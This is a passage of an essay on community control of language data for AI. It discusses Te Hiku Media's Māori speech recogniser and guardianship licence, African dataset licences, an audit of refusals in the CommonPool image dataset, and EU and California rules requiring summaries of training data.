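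Many Santali speakers might value a fair payment and a model that understood their language more than a right to refuse, though the licence alone would not guarantee either. Payment is a poor substitute for refusal when a song is sacred or only some people may hear it, because the community does not want strangers to have the song at any price. Since the licence would cover only recordings that developers can lawfully access, the community's one defence would be to keep the recording off the internet, which would also keep the song from members who have moved to the city.

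## Te Hiku Media and licences written by communities

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted to put its elders' recordings online so that relatives who had moved away could hear them, but did not want to give the recordings to technology companies. It built its own platform and speech recogniser, and wrote a licence that restricts both to uses that benefit Māori. Researchers in Africa have since written licences that let local developers use language data for free and ask foreign companies for something in return. No legislature passed these rules, so they depend on contracts, copyright and physical control of the files.

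### An archive of native speakers

Five iwi (tribes) collectively own Te Hiku, which began in 1990 as a radio station in the town of Kaitāia. The government had suppressed the Māori language, te reo Māori, for decades, and the station aimed to keep its local form alive. On a programme called *Te Hāora o te Reo*, Cissy Midtgard interviewed elders on many subjects, mainly so that listeners could hear how they spoke. The archive now holds about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century, according to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, NVIDIA's account of a customer.

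In 2013 the elders agreed that the recordings should go online. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) explains that about 84 percent of the five iwi's members live outside the far north. Te Hiku decided against relying on YouTube and Facebook. Google's terms let the company make derivative works from what people upload, and Te Hiku thought this could include training a model and selling it as a service. Instead, Te Hiku built its own platform, which about 20 Māori radio stations now use. Each station controls what it shares there and how.

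Transcribing native speakers by hand was slow, so in 2018 Te Hiku used a government grant to start training a speech recogniser. The recogniser needed recordings of people reading known sentences. Staff first explained the project to elders and invited them to the station to read phrases aloud. They then ran a public campaign, and more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days. They read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech.

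Te Hiku collected these recordings under its guardianship licence, which limits their use to the benefit of Māori. Meta paid the speakers it commissioned for its 2025 models, but published their recordings for anyone to use. The people who read for Te Hiku could find out beforehand what the recordings were for and who would keep them.

### Measuring accuracy in te reo

*Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Te Hiku's own team, reports that the station's first speech recognition model learned from nearly 400 hours of labelled speech. The word error rate has since fallen from 27 to 10 percent. This rate is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, misses or adds for every 100 spoken. NVIDIA puts accuracy at 92 percent for te reo and 82 percent for speech that mixes it with English.

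The team trained the later, bilingual model from scratch because it wanted to use only data collected with permission. The model has 120 million parameters, compared with 1.55 billion for the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper and 1 billion for Meta's earlier multilingual model. Te Hiku trains its models on eight processors in a building that its technology chief, Keoni Mahelona, describes as "derelict".

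Duncan and colleagues made their own test because they considered the usual one, FLEURS, poor. Developers use FLEURS, a collection of recorded sentences translated from Wikipedia, to compare speech models across about 100 languages. Its Māori part has four speakers, and the team judged that two of them pronounce the language badly. One translation describes "heavy" traffic as *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy. Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers, and more than ten times as many different sentences, taken largely from interviews and community gatherings. The team gives priority to four native speakers born before 1930, who learned te reo at home with little influence from English.

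As the model improved on those four speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. A company choosing between versions by their FLEURS scores might therefore have rejected the one Te Hiku preferred. However, the model also lost some accuracy on bilingual speech and on younger first-language speakers, who are more likely to use the technology. The team accepted this loss because its main aim was to restore the native speakers' sound.

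The team runs Whisper and Meta's model on the same test, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Te Hiku keeps the recordings private. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the test also favours the dialect of the far north. It is a good measure of whether the model serves Te Hiku's own community, but a weaker measure of how well it would work in the rest of the country.

### Te reo in Whisper

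OpenAI instead trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours it labelled te reo Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). That is more than three times as much as Te Hiku's labelled speech, though some of it may not have been Māori. OpenAI's researchers found that most of what was labelled Welsh in one part of the same collection was English.

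Te Hiku's team asked where the makers of Whisper and FLEURS had found their Indigenous data, who had given them access to it, and who had given them the right to build something from it and release it (quoted in Willison, 2023). In the Hugging Face discussion *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI work with Māori on how others may use their data, then retrain and re-release the model without te reo. Another user replied that the request was on the page of an English-only version. The newer version of Whisper that OpenAI released in November 2023 still transcribes Māori.

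Even if OpenAI had agreed to retrain the model, people would still have had the copies they had already downloaded. Te Hiku's licence could not help either, because OpenAI had never accepted it.

### The guardianship licence

*Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings people entrusted to it, not as their owner. It undertakes to manage the data and everything made from it according to *tikanga* (Māori customs and protocols), and to return any benefit to the people the data came from. The station does not release its data openly, so anyone who wants it has to ask, and Te Hiku decides whether to share it.

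Te Hiku Media's licence has several versions for different tools. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the programming interface to the station's models. Unlike most data protection laws, it is meant to protect the models as well as the data. According to Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, the licence bans surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. Anyone who wants access must first sign a legally binding agreement to respect these limits.

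A television company can get captions for a Māori programme by uploading it to Kaituhi, Te Hiku Media's transcription service, and remains the guardian of its recording. Te Hiku may learn from the recording only if the company makes it available for that purpose. But under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, the company may not use the service to build a Māori dataset or language model. OpenAI and other developers similarly prohibit using their models' output to train competitors. Te Hiku's reason is different, but the restriction also protects its position as the main supplier of Māori speech technology.

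Learners who use Rongo, the station's pronunciation app, get more control as individuals. The app analyses their speech on the phone, and no data leaves the phone unless they choose to share a recording. Te Hiku Media then becomes the guardian of the recording and its scores. The station can use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, but only in line with tikanga and the revival of the language.

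Te Hiku's contributors therefore have most of the five powers. They know about the training, can refuse it, and share in the gains through tools in their own language. The model is also subject to conditions, though Te Hiku sets them. Contributors have the least power over withdrawal, because the Rongo licence has no procedure for removing a shared recording from a model already trained on it. Te Hiku could add one, since it calls the text a "living license" that will change over time, but contributors also have to trust the station not to loosen the terms.

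### CARE and OCAP

Te Hiku's licence belongs to a wider movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, whose best-known principles are OCAP and CARE. First Nations in Canada developed OCAP in the late 1990s, while planning a health survey. The letters stand for:

- **Ownership:** a community collectively owns information about itself, as a person owns their personal information.
- **Control:** the community decides how others collect, use and share that information.
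- **Access:** members can see information about themselves and their community, whoever holds it.
- **Possession:** the community physically holds the data.

Possession matters because whoever holds the files can use them, even if a contract gives ownership to someone else. Kenya negotiated ownership of the health data it agreed to share with the United States, but would have had little control over copies held abroad. Te Hiku keeps the files, the model and the processors in its own building.

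The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the FAIR principles, which researchers use to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, by addressing who benefits from data and who controls it. A dataset of Māori speech on a public website could meet every FAIR principle while all the profit from it went to a company overseas.

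Kukutai gives an example of collective benefit from the Covid-19 pandemic, when New Zealand's iwi used aggregated Māori vaccination rates to direct vaccination teams to particular neighbourhoods. They could see the rates on Te Whata, a data platform built for them. Kenya's agreement also involved dashboards of health totals, but it gave access to a foreign government.

### Rights that no individual holds

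Data protection law does not fit these principles well because it relies on individual consent. If Mere, a teacher in Kaitāia, sells recordings of her voice to a foreign company that is building a synthetic Māori voice, the rest of the community has no legal ground to object.

Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist, told The Spinoff (*Reclaiming the future*, 2025) that individual ownership of data is a Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea. He said that information about a family or tribe is collective, and that many people hold it at any one time. The elders in Te Hiku's archive are an example. New Zealand's Privacy Act generally protects only living people, so it doesn't cover speakers born in the nineteenth century, though their descendants may care a great deal about what happens to the recordings of their voices.

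Collective control can also harm individuals. If an iwi could forbid Mere to sell recordings of her own voice, it would restrict her speech and income. Te Hiku's licence governs only the data and tools the station holds, so it does not go that far. This is probably the right limit for a private licence, but it means Te Hiku protects an archive and not the language as a whole.

### What New Zealand law and the Treaty add

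The Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures. The law recognises the Māori language as a taonga, and many Māori regard data as one too. But the Treaty binds the Crown, not OpenAI, and courts can generally enforce it only where Parliament has written it into a statute. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, mostly makes recommendations.

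The Treaty has still been useful to Te Hiku. Treaty claims about the language and state broadcasting in the 1980s and 1990s helped create the network of iwi radio stations. The government later paid for much of Te Hiku's research, and by 2022 the station had received $15 million in funding, according to Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*. The money did more for Māori control of a speech model than any data law did, though it also made the work dependent on government budgets.

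The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their traditional knowledge and oral traditions. However, Te Kotahi Research Institute (2024) at the University of Waikato points out that the declaration creates no direct means of enforcement, and that intellectual property law still does not fully protect Māori data and knowledge. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law.

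Māori organisations have written their own rules for public bodies. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works on data for the national forum of iwi leaders, produced a Māori Data Governance Model for the public service and added a framework for AI in October 2025. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) lists the framework's safeguards, which include regular checks for bias, clear accountability and the ability to leave a system that turns out to be prejudiced. The trust also wants an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use.

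Kirikowhai Mikaere, the trust's lead technician, told RNZ that people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in developing AI. A register would let Māori find out about some of these uses. But the trust can only urge agencies to adopt the framework, which would not apply to foreign developers. Te Papa, the national museum, acknowledges Māori data governance in its *AI Governance Policy* (2025). *Māori data and AI guidance for business*, published on data.govt.nz, advises companies to work with Māori and explain how they use the data, but neither document gives an iwi a claim in court.

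New Zealand courts can therefore most easily enforce the ordinary rules of contract and copyright. Te Hiku uses both to protect an interest that neither was designed to protect.

### Licences for African languages

Standard open licences give everyone the same permissions. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that this is unfair to the people who create African datasets. A student in Kisumu and a company in California can download the same recordings, but only the company has the money and computing power to make much from them.

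Okorie and Omino's alternative is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which African researchers launched in Dakar in September 2024. *NOODL*, from CIPIT, a law research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, sets out the terms. People in developing countries may use, change and share a dataset freely, but must share it under the same licence and keep the data within developing countries. Users elsewhere must pay royalties or provide other benefits to the creators. All users must credit the contributors and respect the rights of local communities.

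The second of these obligations on local users is a localisation rule, written by researchers instead of a government. On a strict reading, the student in Kisumu could not upload the recordings to a rented server in Virginia or Frankfurt, even if that were the cheapest place to train her model. Meanwhile, a large Indian or Brazilian company would presumably get the free terms, because the licence separates users by country, not wealth.

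In 2025, Maseno University in Kenya became the first adopter of the NOODL licence, for datasets in Dholuo, a language of western Kenya. In January 2026, Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) released more than 350 short clips from four radio stations in northern Uganda under the licence. The clips are in English, with Acholi, Lango and other local languages planned. Adoption is still limited, and there seems to be no public record of anyone paying royalties under NOODL or of a creator going to court over it.

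South African researchers proposed a related licence in *The Esethu Framework* (2025), together with a collection of isiXhosa speech read by native speakers. The licence aims to let African developers build on the data while charging outside companies. The income would pay for more recordings in the same languages, whereas NOODL leaves the creators to negotiate a benefit.

Other groups get part of this effect from existing licences. NaijaVoices' *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages* covers two Nigerian languages and is available under Creative Commons terms that allow only non-commercial use. A company has to ask the group for a waiver for commercial use, which gives the group a chance to negotiate.

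| Data | Terms | Can a foreign company train a commercial model? |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's recordings | Access on request, under tikanga | Only if Te Hiku agrees |
| NOODL datasets | Free in developing countries; benefits owed by others | Yes, in return for royalties or other benefits |
| isiXhosa speech under Esethu | Easier terms for African users | Yes, for a fee |
| NaijaVoices | Non-commercial use, with credit | Only with a waiver |
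| Common Voice | No conditions | Yes, without asking |

Common Voice, run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collects recordings of volunteers around the world reading sentences aloud. Mozilla gives up all rights in the recordings, so users do not have to credit it. Mahelona compares this to the taking of Indigenous artefacts for museums in the eighteenth century. The comparison is harsh on a project that depends on volunteers, but volunteers who agree to unconditional release also decide for others who speak the language. Mozilla has since launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform that hosts datasets, including the clips from Uganda, under their creators' own terms.

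Creative Commons, whose licences are the usual choice for open data, has also become more cautious. Its *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026) raises the possibility that the organisation could be clearer about where its licences do not work, and could accept the limits of using licences to solve these problems.

### Enforcing a licence against people who never signed it

A contract binds only those who accept it. Someone who copies recordings from Whare Kōrero and trains a model on them has signed no agreement with Te Hiku. A developer who fine-tunes a model that a NOODL user trained has signed no agreement either, and may never have seen the dataset or its terms.

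Copyright fills part of the gap, because it applies even to people who have never read the licence. Te Hiku probably owns the copyright in many of its recordings, so copying them without permission can be an infringement. But copyright does not cover the grammar and vocabulary that a model learns from the recordings. Te Hiku would also have to prove that a developer had used its files, which is difficult when companies do not publish their sources. And a foreign court might excuse the training, as the Delhi High Court provisionally did with ANI's news articles.

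Scraping also reaches material that communities share online to keep traditions alive, such as musicians' recordings of *taonga pūoro*, traditional Māori instruments. Waatea News' *Digital Colonisation 2.0* reports concern, raised in a debate over AI-generated music, about the unauthorised use of such recordings. A licence in a video's description does not stop a scraper that collects the recording without checking for one.

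Local Contexts, an organisation that supports Indigenous communities, provides digital labels that state a community's conditions for material in libraries and databases. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have put them on wax cylinder recordings from 1890 held by the US Library of Congress. The labels are not legally enforceable, but honest users can learn from them what the community wants, which they could not learn from an old recording with no living owner. Creative Commons and Local Contexts' *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Data* (2026) encourages this practice for collections that the law treats as free to use.

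Te Hiku's best protection is that most people can reach its main models only through its own servers. The signed agreement works because Te Hiku can refuse or withdraw access. A community that publishes a dataset for download loses that control, and a NOODL creator in Uganda would have to sue a company abroad to regain it. Community licences are therefore strongest when the community can afford to run the service itself.

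### Whose tikanga?

A licence based on "the community" needs someone to speak for that community. New Zealand has more than 100 iwi with their own dialects and knowledge, and Te Hiku belongs to five of them. It has a good mandate in the far north, where elders approved its direction in 2013, trustees represent the five iwi, and local people have known the station for more than 30 years. But that mandate does not give Te Hiku authority over te reo as a whole.

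This hardly matters for Te Hiku's own archive, but it becomes a problem when other iwi use its tools. Suppose a South Island tribe uploads its elders' interviews to Kaituhi and wants to train its own speech recogniser on the transcripts. Although the tribe remains the guardian of its recordings, as the licence is worded it would be breaking the rule against building Māori datasets. Te Hiku could give permission, and probably would, but one group of iwi would still be deciding what another tribe may do with its own stories.

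Māori also disagree on the best way to govern AI, or at least work on it separately. Waatea News (2026) reports that Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori expert on data and ethics, has published his own framework to help iwi and other Māori organisations judge whether an AI system fits their tikanga. Local Contexts has a label for material in which more than one community has rights. None of these settles what happens when one group allows a use and another refuses it. In practice, the most permissive speaker of a shared language decides, because a company needs only one willing source.

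Te Hiku's decisions could also be more transparent. It publishes no criteria for approving requests and no process for appealing refusals. A company that finds the process arbitrary can go elsewhere, but a Māori developer with a worthwhile project has fewer alternatives. Te Hiku could answer much of this objection by giving written reasons for each refusal, without giving up any control.

### Keeping data closed while serving speakers

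Restrictive terms may leave a language poorly served. About 190,000 people can hold a conversation in te reo, and many of them use assistants and phones made by foreign companies. If those companies have little good Māori data, their products will make mistakes, and children will pick up those mistakes. Volunteers for Common Voice, an open collection, have recorded more than 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Any developer can use the recordings, including a start-up in Kigali with no money for a licence.

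Te Hiku built its first recogniser with free software from Mozilla and its later ones with free software from NVIDIA, but it does not offer its own work on the same terms. The station argues in its licences that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so opening its data would mainly help companies that are already far ahead. Mahelona says the companies would profit, and Māori would have "the privilege of being 'saved.'" In November 2026, Māori technologist Amber Craig similarly warned that value leaves the community when Māori hand data to companies that do not care about them (Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

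The reply is persuasive where the community can build a good tool itself, as Te Hiku has done. A large collection is also less necessary than it used to be. Two researchers, Keegan and Eng, made a synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings, according to Telkom University's *Maori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026). Its word error rate, which measures how reliably the spoken words can be understood, was 6.78 percent. This is not comparable with Te Hiku's figure for transcription. The software runs on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, so the recordings need not go to a large company.

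Few other language communities, however, have what Te Hiku has: an archive built up over 30 years, a staff of data scientists and $15 million. NVIDIA reports similar projects among Native Hawaiians and the Mohawk in Canada, but a village with 300 speakers and no funding may have to choose between a free foreign tool and none. For such a community, a licence that charges companies or requires them to supply the finished tool would probably be more useful than a refusal.

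Te Hiku could also improve other companies' products without releasing its archive. Outside developers could send it their models to run on its private test, and it could return the scores and a list of common mistakes. Te Hiku already works with researchers who contact it about Māori speech recognition, and its language experts could explain mistakes such as misreading the meaning of *taumaha*.

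## Checking where training data came from

Licences, consent forms and transfer rules do little good if nobody can find out which data a developer used. Most developers of large models keep their training data private, so researchers study the public datasets that many models are trained on. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data.

### Refusals in an image dataset

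CommonPool is a public list of 12.8 billion images on the web, with the address of each image file and the text that accompanied it. Researchers compiled the list from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, and people had downloaded CommonPool more than two million times by July 2025. It overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, a list used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, so it gives some idea of what commercial developers have used.

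Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, searched CommonPool for signs that people had refused or limited the use of their images. They lacked the storage and computing power for the whole list, so they used two smaller versions, with 12.8 million and 128 million entries. They tried to download the images for the entries with English captions. Almost a quarter of the links no longer worked, which left 4.8 million images from the smaller version and 47.7 million from the larger.

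The researchers looked for copyright notices in the captions, in text visible in the images and in the metadata that cameras and editing software attach to a file. In the larger sample, 1.22 million images (2.55 percent) had one. The smaller sample gave almost the same rate, so they estimate that about 122 million English entries in the full list have notices. About nine in ten notices were in the metadata, and searching only the captions would have found 8 percent of all the notices.

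A copyright notice shows that someone claims the work but not whether they object to AI training, so this is not a count of refusals. American copyright also protects a photograph without any notice.

Watermarks were more common. Lee and colleagues checked 955 images by hand and found watermarks on 106, which implies that 9 to 13 percent of the images in the dataset have them. A developer who wanted to respect watermarks would have trouble doing so automatically, because software could not find them reliably. One detector that was right 97 percent of the time on a standard test found only half of the watermarked images in this sample, and most of the images it flagged had no watermark.

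The researchers also examined the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, about 45 percent of each sample. Around 60 percent of those images came from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping, though few of the terms mention AI. A third came from sites that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use.

### Robots.txt

A website can refuse crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, through a file called robots.txt. The file names crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, and lists the parts of the site that each may visit. Compliance is voluntary in many places, though Lee and colleagues report that the file is legally enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research.

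In the smaller sample, 1.13 million images came from hosts with rules for at least one crawler. Nearly half of those came from hosts that blocked GPTBot completely. Bans on all crawlers were rare, so site owners seem to object to AI training rather than to copying in general.

These refusals don't work against people who use CommonPool, because they have to download each image from its original address, and their software does not identify itself as an AI crawler by default. A site owner who wants to forbid AI training but blocks only GPTBot therefore does not stop a start-up from fetching the same picture and training on it.

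Websites can also refuse crawling too late to keep their images out of a dataset. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, yet about 314,000 images in the sample came from hosts that now block its crawler, CCBot, completely. Lee and colleagues think the hosts added the rule after Common Crawl had copied the pages. CommonPool still contains links that send downloaders to those hosts.

Checking for machine-readable refusals is a weaker safeguard for older web archives. *RefinedGAW* (2026), for example, is a dataset built from an archive of German academic websites that begins in 2012, and refusals aimed at data mining did not exist for most of the archive's early years. The lack of a refusal in 2012 therefore does not mean that the site owner agreed.

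Robots.txt also leaves the decision to refuse scraping with whoever runs the website. A photographer who posts on Pinterest cannot edit Pinterest's file. A platform may even block scrapers to sell its users' posts itself. Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI, and in 2025 it sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping them. Lee and colleagues want a common protocol that lets data owners state their wishes about AI training, preferably by opting in.

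### What the audit left out

Lee and colleagues checked only images with English captions, which excluded about half of CommonPool. They did so because the legal force of a refusal depends on the country, and they studied American law. It is therefore unclear whether sites in languages such as Hausa or Māori refuse more or less often than English ones. Such sites might refuse less often, since a small community site may have nobody who keeps track of new crawlers.

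The results for web domains cover only the 50 largest hosts, and nearly half of the images from those hosts were on cloud servers or hosting services. A hosting service's terms may differ from those of the site that displayed the image, so the true share of images from sites that prohibit scraping could be higher or lower than 60 percent.

### The Data Provenance Initiative

In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 percent of them and often listed the wrong one for the rest. The initiative published its corrected records as a searchable library. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a collection of openly licensed and public domain text, used the library to select openly licensed datasets whose original sources were in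 the public domain.

In 2024 the initiative examined 14,000 web domains behind three large text collections. Over a single year, site owners had used robots.txt to close off about 5 percent of the text in one of them, C4. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28 percent. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4. A site's terms and its robots.txt file often contradicted each other, for example when the terms prohibited crawling but the file allowed it.

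The initiative then audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets in 608 languages. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80 percent of the source material in the widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. A developer who checked only the licence on a dataset's download page would therefore often have broken the content creators' terms. The initiative also found that the relative coverage of languages and regions had not improved significantly since 2013.

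### One photograph, from a web page to a model

Suppose Abena, a weaver in Kumasi, Ghana, photographs a kente cloth for her online shop. Her page credits her by name and forbids reuse.

| Step | What happens | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The page displays the photograph, but the image file sits on a cloud company's server | Nothing yet |
| Crawl | Common Crawl copies the page and records its address and the date | Any refusal Abena adds later |
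| Image list | CommonPool's makers extract the address of the image file and the caption | The address of the shop's page, and with it her terms |
| Filtered dataset | Software keeps about one entry in nine, and a model writes new captions | Abena's name, if a developer uses only the new captions |
| Fine-tuning set | Someone generates questions and answers about the pictures and publishes them under a new licence | The link to the original list, unless they record it |
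| Model | A developer trains on the set and releases the weights | Everything the documentation leaves out |

The most damaging loss is the page's address, because without it people see only a cloud company's server and can't look up Abena's terms. Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets include the address.

The difference between the licences is easier to miss. Recap-DataComp-1B, a dataset filtered from CommonPool and given new captions, has a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit. The licence can cover the captions but cannot give anyone rights to the photograph, because Abena never agreed to its terms.

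Recording these details during collection is much easier than recovering them later. *PRITES* (2025), a framework for research with scraped data, describes software that can automatically log request times and failed downloads. Researchers can partly infer other details from old scripts, but they usually can't recover reasons and assumptions unless somebody wrote them down.

### The European summary

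The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-weight. The obligation began in August 2025 for new models, while older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes the form and the level of detail:

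- **Size:** The developer picks one of three broad ranges for each type of data.
- **Public datasets:** The developer names each dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of its public data of that type, and describes the rest in general terms.
- **Scraped websites:** The developer names its crawlers and lists the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content. Small companies list 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.
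- **Licensed and private data:** The developer states whether it has licensed data, but names a private dataset from another source only if its use is already public.
- **Refusals:** The developer explains how it respected rights holders who opted out of data mining.

Developers do not have to identify individual works or records, or reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources. Open Future, a European think tank, objects to the size ranges in its critique *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* because it had proposed exact figures. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal blog, points out that Gemini 3 Pro falls in the same range as an open model with three billion parameters.

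The 3 percent rule works badly for small languages. If a developer used 1 million hours of public audio datasets, it would have to name only those with more than 30,000 hours. The 300 hours of Māori readings that Te Hiku collected are a hundredth of that threshold.

The domain list could help more. If a developer scraped 5 million sites, it would have to list 500,000 of them. Most sites have only a few pages, so a community radio station with a large archive might well be on the list. The rule has caused some confusion, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, but even a reading that favors developers would give communities something to search.

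### Two published summaries

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one of the most capable models available. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a family of open-weight models that the institute trained on public data.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
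| Languages | One sentence, with no language named except English | More than 1,000 languages, with links to the datasets that supplied them |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with no version | 18 datasets, with links |
| Most-scraped domains | Categories such as government resources and community sites | No list |
| Refusals | Respects rules against GPTBot, including for public datasets where it can find them | Removes text from sites that had refused a common AI crawler by January 2025, including pages copied since 2013 |
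| Conversations with users | Uses some, subject to privacy settings | Uses none |

Te Hiku could not learn from OpenAI's summary whether GPT-6 Astra had trained on its website. Common Crawl publishes a new version every month or two, and the summary does not say which version OpenAI used, so nobody can check which pages it contained. OpenAI also says its crawled data begins in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, and does not explain who collected the earliest material. It does disclose that earlier GPT models generated some of the training data, so a person's words could have influenced GPT-6 Astra through an earlier model.

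The Swiss summary is much more useful. Its 18 datasets include the speech collection that Meta published in 2025, so the person who talked about nesting birds could find out that a Swiss institute had used it. A community could also download the text in its language and search for its own web address, though this would take technical skill and a fair amount of storage.

Abena might also find her photograph, because the institute lists Recap-DataComp-1B. She would have to search about a billion entries for a cloud server address she may never have seen. Her refusal might have had no effect, because the institute names two image datasets that it filtered for robots.txt refusals, and Recap-DataComp-1B is not one of them.

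### Enforcement since August 2026

The largest developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still trying to understand the requirements. The researchers found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft had answered the template's question about public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information."

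The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. The lab is at Trinity College Dublin and includes two of the researchers behind the January search. By 2 December the lab had found 80 summaries and considered 46 more to be missing, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

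The lab gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gives Apertus 1.5 a B+ and an A+. The grades involve some judgment, since the researchers chose how to weight each question. The grades also favour developers with simple data sources. Bria, an image company that trains only on licensed pictures, scored well partly because the template requires little information about licensed data.

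Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They included questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. As of early December, the office does not seem to have fined anyone over a summary. It has opened a complaint tool, which a community could use to report a missing domain list. But the office will not check whether a developer used a particular work, so Abena would still have to prove that herself.

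### California's act

California's training data transparency act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have released to Californians since 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence uses. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including:

- their sources or owners;
- the approximate number of data points;
- the dates of collection;
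- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material.

The question about personal information improves on the European template, which covers user data but not personal data in general, but for a large model the answer will almost always be yes. The act has no template, no required list of domains and no penalty of its own, so a developer can probably comply in a page or two. A community would be unlikely to learn from such a page that its data was used. Chinese regulators can ask a developer for more detail about its sources, but the public does not see the answers.

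### Trade secrets and cost

xAI sued California just before the act took effect, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the act while the case continued. The argument has some merit. Developers use similar training methods, so the choice, filtering and proportions of their data are a large part of what distinguishes their models. The European Commission accepted this when it decided that developers need not reveal their exact mix.

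Trade secrecy is a weaker argument against listing domains than against fuller disclosure. A list of websites does not reveal how a developer filtered the pages or how often the model saw them, and competitors can already crawl the same sites. Developers may also have a legal reason for secrecy, since a detailed list of sources could help people sue. In 2025 American judges treated training by Anthropic and Meta as fair use, but claims that the companies had obtained books from pirate sites continued.

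Small developers have shown that the summaries are affordable. Pleias, a French start-up, received the lab's highest grades, while companies with far more money received Cs and Ds. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, also finds that open-source developers are ahead. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Swiss institute had no licensing contracts or user conversations to protect. Reconstructing old records can also be expensive, so the European Commission lets developers of older models explain gaps in what they know.

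### Records, countries and languages

The most complete form of disclosure would list every record. *RefinedGAW* comes close by publishing each document's web address, crawl version and quality scores, but not its text. It takes this form because European law is clearer about mining a collection than about redistributing it. With such an index, anyone could check whether their site was in the dataset.

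A public index of a whole training set could cause harm. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and its makers withdrew the dataset. An index would also show strangers where to find old photographs that people had forgotten.

A search service would avoid most of these problems. Abena would enter her shop's address, and the developer would have to tell her whether it had used anything from there. The European Commission recommends that developers voluntarily offer a similar service to rights holders. A compulsory service would help individuals more than a longer summary would, and it would reveal little to competitors. Somebody would still have to check that the answers were true. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of which data a developer used in training. An auditor could check these proofs without seeing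 the data, but it is uncertain whether they would be practical for pretraining the largest models.

Governments might prefer a breakdown of training data by country. Kenya's regulator, for example, could then see how much of a model's data came from Kenya and decide whether to investigate. But it is often unclear which country a web page belongs to, as the African Union's conflicting definitions of data sovereignty show. The European template covers national characteristics only where the information is readily available.

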